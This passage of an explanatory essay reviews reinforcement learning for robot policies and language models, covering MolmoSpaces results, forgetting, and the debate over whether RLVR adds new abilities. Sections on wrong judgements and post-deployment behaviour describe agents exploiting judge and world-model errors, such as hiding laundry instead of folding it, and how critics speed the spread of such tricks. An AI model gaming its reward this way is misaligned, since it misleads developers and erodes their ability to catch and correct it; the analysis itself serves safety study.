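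OGPO's results on wine bottles show the risk of changing the policy. Even after 144 tasks, it succeeded on them far less often than π0.5, although it had improved on most other objects. Best-of-32 avoided this, presumably because π0.5 could still propose the right movements and the critic only had to select them. However, even with the policy unchanged, best-of-32 did worse than π0.5 on unseen objects after training on one or four objects, because its critic had too little training to choose well among good proposals.

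These gains were limited to grasping and lifting. Korniak and colleagues also tried filtered self-imitation and best-of-32 on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that differ much more in their layouts, movements and goals. With up to 64 training tasks, neither method improved performance on unseen tasks. Filtered self-imitation substantially reduced the agent's ability, while best-of-32 reduced it only a little. Best-of-32 also barely improved performance on the 64 practised tasks. Practice therefore generalised when the new tasks needed movements like the practised ones, but the study provides no evidence of a general improvement in learning or acting.

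The researchers deliberately chose kinds of task that π0.5 could already do some of the time, so the study doesn't show whether the loop can teach a robot something it has never managed. All the experiments took place in simulation. Best-of-32 might be too slow on a real robot, since it took about half a second per decision, 3.5 times as long as taking the first proposal. Using eight proposals worked nearly as well and took less than half as long as using 32.

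An agent improved in this way can be better at a held-out task from its first attempt, but it doesn't learn from that task while performing it. The study is therefore evidence that rewards can improve a policy beyond its demonstrations, and that the improvement can carry over to held-out tasks. It doesn't test whether a model with fixed weights can learn from rewards in its context.

### Wrong judgements

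The simulator could always detect whether the robot had lifted the object. In most real tasks the judge can be wrong, and the loop then trains the agent on the judge's errors. Suppose that in the bandit the judge counts 80% of the pulls of arm 2 as successes, although that arm succeeds only 25% of the time, and judges the other arms correctly. A copy of an expert that trains by filtered self-imitation improves at first, because filtering quickly removes the three arms that the judge seldom counts as successful. Its true reward rises from 0.55 to 0.66 in three rounds. Then arm 2 slowly displaces the best arm, and after 22 rounds the agent's true reward is lower than when it started, even though the judge's scores have risen throughout.

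A critic would lead to the same error much sooner. Once the critic has learned from these judgements that arm 2 is worth 0.80 and the best arm 0.75, an agent that uses best-of-32 almost always pulls arm 2 and earns about 0.27. Acting on small differences in value helps when the values are right, but it also makes an agent exploit mistakes quickly.

Some mistakes occur because the judge's input lacks relevant information. In one task that Ghasemipour and colleagues studied, a two-armed robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers had to add a small reward from the simulator for full insertion. A real robot would need another sensor or a person to check.

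Generated worlds add another source of error. *Physical AI* warns that a policy can learn to exploit a world model's mistakes, which inflates the estimate of its return. For instance, an agent might learn to walk through a wall that the model sometimes fails to draw. The survey recommends using such models to generate extra data and screen candidate policies, and measuring actual outcomes on physical robots. Collecting experience in batches makes this testing easier, because developers can check each new version before it collects more data.

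### Forgetting

Any update that helps with one task can change how the agent behaves on others, because the tasks share the same weights. For example, practice on one bandit machine can make a player favour the same arm on other machines. The single-task results in MolmoSpaces show this effect in a large model.

Korniak and colleagues compared updating all of π0.5 by filtered self-imitation with updating only the part that produces movements. Updating everything gave results more than 12 points better on the practised tasks and in new scenes. But on unseen objects it left the model 10.6 points worse than π0.5, compared with 2.2 points worse for the smaller update. In separate tests on LIBERO, they found that too many updates per round could reduce success even on the practised tasks.

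RECAP limits how much such changes build up by starting each round from the original pretrained model and retraining it on all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. It requires more training, and the retrained model can still lose abilities that the task data don't exercise.

An agent can also lose abilities unrelated to its tasks. After supervised and reinforcement learning on games, but before the self-improvement experiments, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. These are relative drops, so a science score of 80% would fall to about 64%. The *SIMA 2* team, which had mixed general data into the training to limit such losses, calls them modest. They are small compared with the loss of conversational ability that other researchers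 have reported after training on actions alone, but users of a general assistant would notice them.

### Behaviour that changes after deployment

An agent that keeps learning after deployment may stop behaving as it did in testing. It could find an unintended way to score well, such as hiding laundry instead of folding it, and further updates would then reinforce that behaviour.

Some people argue that agents built on prediction are relatively safe as they improve themselves. Such an agent begins by acting like the people in its recordings. If it then improves by imitating its own best attempts, a harmful trick should spread slowly, because one unusual attempt hardly changes the model's predictions. People would see the trick occasionally before it became common and could step in.

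Suppose an agent keeps its last 10,000 attempts and imitates the top 5%, and one of those 500 attempts used the trick. After retraining, it uses the trick about 0.2% of the time. Over the next 10,000 attempts this produces about 20 cases, which all reach the top 5% and make up 4% of that group. The following 10,000 attempts produce about 400 cases, or 80% of the top group. The warning period lasts only two rounds of retraining, which a large fleet of robots could get through in days.

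A model trained to predict the actions that accompanied a given score learns to behave like past attempts with that score, so 499 ordinary attempts outweigh one that used a trick to get an enormous score. Some argue that a capable model could still change its behaviour at once, because that one attempt could teach it that such scores are possible and how to get them. This is wrong when the target is the top 5%, as long as a program sets it from the recorded scores. But if someone asks the agent for the highest score on record, the ordinary attempts no longer outweigh the trick, because only the attempt that used it has that score.

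The reassuring argument is also much weaker for agents with critics. If the policy proposes the trick once in 500 draws, the trick appears among 32 proposals about 6% of the time, and a critic that has learned to rate it highest will choose it every time it appears. The agent then uses the trick about 30 times as often as the policy alone would, even before any update to the policy. The methods that generalised best in MolmoSpaces could therefore also spread a bad habit fastest.

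The batch methods let developers freeze the weights while the agent collects experience and test each new version before releasing it. The tests have to include tasks the agent hasn't practised. Testing OGPO only on its 144 training tasks would have shown a large improvement but missed that the robot had become much worse at picking up wine bottles.

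## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Language models can practise much as robots do if a program can check their answers. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, roughly as lowering the temperature did for the chess models.

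Most of the studies in this dispute use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight, and answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight are correct, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so GRPO depends on occasional successes just as filtered self-imitation does.

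### Allowing many attempts

The dispute centres on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A failed first attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, but 256 attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time.

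In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on others, such as the AIME24 competition. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

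The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models, which had no reinforcement learning, caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

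The gap widened with more training. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 competition-style problems that Yue and colleagues kept out of training.

| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no new ones. They also cite the high probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Their data contain some exceptions, such as a comparison of six training algorithms on the MATH500 test, where every trained model still beat the base model at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

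In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 by predicting its written reasoning. The model then solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had, which reinforcement learning had failed to achieve. The student gained abilities that its teacher already had. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so the result leaves open where the teacher's abilities came from.

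### How training loses rare solutions

The same kind of forgetting that affected the robots can make a model lose solutions it used to find. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 95%, but the style of reasoning that suits A crowds out the style that works for B, and B drops to 0.05%. The average first-attempt success rate rises from 16% to 48%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

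In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training makes this kind of loss likely. If even one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, its success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on a few solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard set of problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

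A model can learn to solve new problems during training even when the total number it solves falls. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of others were lost. Chance explains part of the change in both directions, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail it 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. They got better evidence by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, with a reward of −1 for wrong answers so that the model still had something to learn from. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

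*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that problems the base model solves only through repeated sampling are most at risk. So the decline that Yue and colleagues measured is real, but it shows only that losses outweighed gains, and there could still have been gains.

### Longer training

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. ProRL trains for more steps on more varied tasks. Training normally keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, called the reference, and ProRL periodically resets this reference. Liu and colleagues argue that the trained model can then solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that these gains came on tasks where the base model was weak, specifically puzzles with letters arranged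 in two dimensions.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right, because early training may narrow what a model can solve and prolonged training may widen it. But longer training alone can't explain the widening, since more training made pass@256 worse in the experiments by Yue's and Chen's groups. The variety of tasks or the resets may matter more.

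*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by a group of practitioners, says that their base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. Because of this result, the group cancelled a planned longer run, which saved money but, as they acknowledge, left the ProRL recipe untested.

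ProRL also does not establish whether a skill was missing from pretraining, which is hard to check in a language model. In several later studies, researchers avoided this problem by inventing tasks, as Kirsch and colleagues did with scrambled digits, or by controlling the pretraining themselves.

### Skills absent from pretraining

Sun and colleagues invented a programming language based on an old computer game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to learn the language's rules from an explanation in the prompt. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, and all 12,800 failed, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%.

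The model learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail rewards, as expected with GRPO when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding it for the share of tests its program passed, then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 more steps, it solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved all the test puzzles.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution even with partial credit. In separate experiments on simulating bouncing balls, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had practised separately, but the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics.

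In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. It learned rules for replacing strings of letters, one step at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time took more tokens than that. The pretrained model failed all 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

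The model did this by merging steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". Most of the merged steps were valid, even though the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Filtered self-imitation on the same problems improved faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Unlike self-imitation, GRPO also discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts.

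This is good evidence for behaviour that no demonstrator showed, since the pretraining data contained only single steps. But the new ability is fairly narrow. The problems were hard because of the token limit, and the pretrained model might have solved some of them with a higher limit.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, using made-up names for the operations. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for single steps, again within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that appeared in no demonstration and that no training problem required. Qwen's pretraining data surely included Boolean logic, so the model may have been reconstructing something it had already learned under other names.

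### What the base model has to supply

The results depend on how close a task is to what the model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the models' range, raised pass@128 on those problems and on still longer ones. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the disagreement, because standard mathematics tests cover material that models have already learned thoroughly in pretraining.

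They also tested whether reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. It worked when simple examples from the new setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but failed at 0.1% or less.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between having the parts of a skill and being able to combine them. The parts are two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem requires two to four operations in sequence. The table shows first-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning.

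| What the model learned first | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

Performing both operations perfectly wasn't enough for the two Qwen models to improve. Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, but it improved because it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one attempt in 20,000. This gave the training some correct solutions to reinforce.

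Such rare successes may also explain why two other studies disagree. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that reinforcement learning couldn't do this unless the model had first seen some combined examples.

Most of the improvement in their experiments came from choosing between known methods. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. On longer puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the score of the model taught both methods from 47% to 96%, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The score of the model taught only to work forwards rose from 57% to 58%. They saw no new methods emerge, but they ran at most 1,000 training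 steps, and the shortcuts in the experiment with merged steps took thousands of training steps to appear.

### What pass@k leaves out

A lucky guess counts as a success, and becomes more likely as $k$ grows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME24, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Their programming results show the same pattern, and passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible. Guessing therefore doesn't explain their finding, though it may inflate some of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by counting an answer only if every step was right.

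*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that sampling at a higher temperature partly offsets the narrowing. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, the base model still performed better.

With no limit on $k$, the measure becomes meaningless because no model lacks any ability by that standard. Even a program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will produce any given 20-token solution about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Yue and colleagues make the same point and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This is a fair answer for their problems, but it also weakens the general claim that reinforcement learning only brings out what is already there. If a base model would need a billion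 attempts and the trained one needs ten, the base model lacked the ability for all practical purposes.

Measuring ability by pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. A player who makes twenty random pulls on the five-armed bandit has a 99% chance of pulling the best arm at least once, without knowing which it was. A proof checker or a set of tests can pick out the one good answer in 256. Without such a check, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use, and making it reliable is most of what a user would want from training.

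### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, language models began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a result on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists other results, including a new lower bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

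No demonstrator had produced these proofs, so the models can't have copied them whole. But producing them didn't necessarily require a new ability. The proofs may combine known techniques in a way the base model could also have found, if very rarely. One mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* recognised very similar ideas in the literature, which the model hadn't credited. This suggests that pretraining contributed substantially.

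Search can also contribute. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on a problem about the equations of fluid motion, at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the agents had worked independently and each had a one in 5,000 chance of solving the problem, at least one would have succeeded 86% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could solve such a problem reliably.

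Context also mattered for one OpenAI proof. Scientific American reports that the prompt consisted mostly of instructions meant to make the model put in enough effort, and that it told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Agents that read each other's partial results are adapting in context, whatever they learned in training.

The unit distance result is more informative about training, because OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. That makes pretraining and reinforcement learning the likelier sources, but it doesn't separate their contributions. To separate them, a lab would have to give the same problem to the model from before reinforcement learning, with the same prompt and number of attempts, and use a proof checker to see whether any attempt succeeded.
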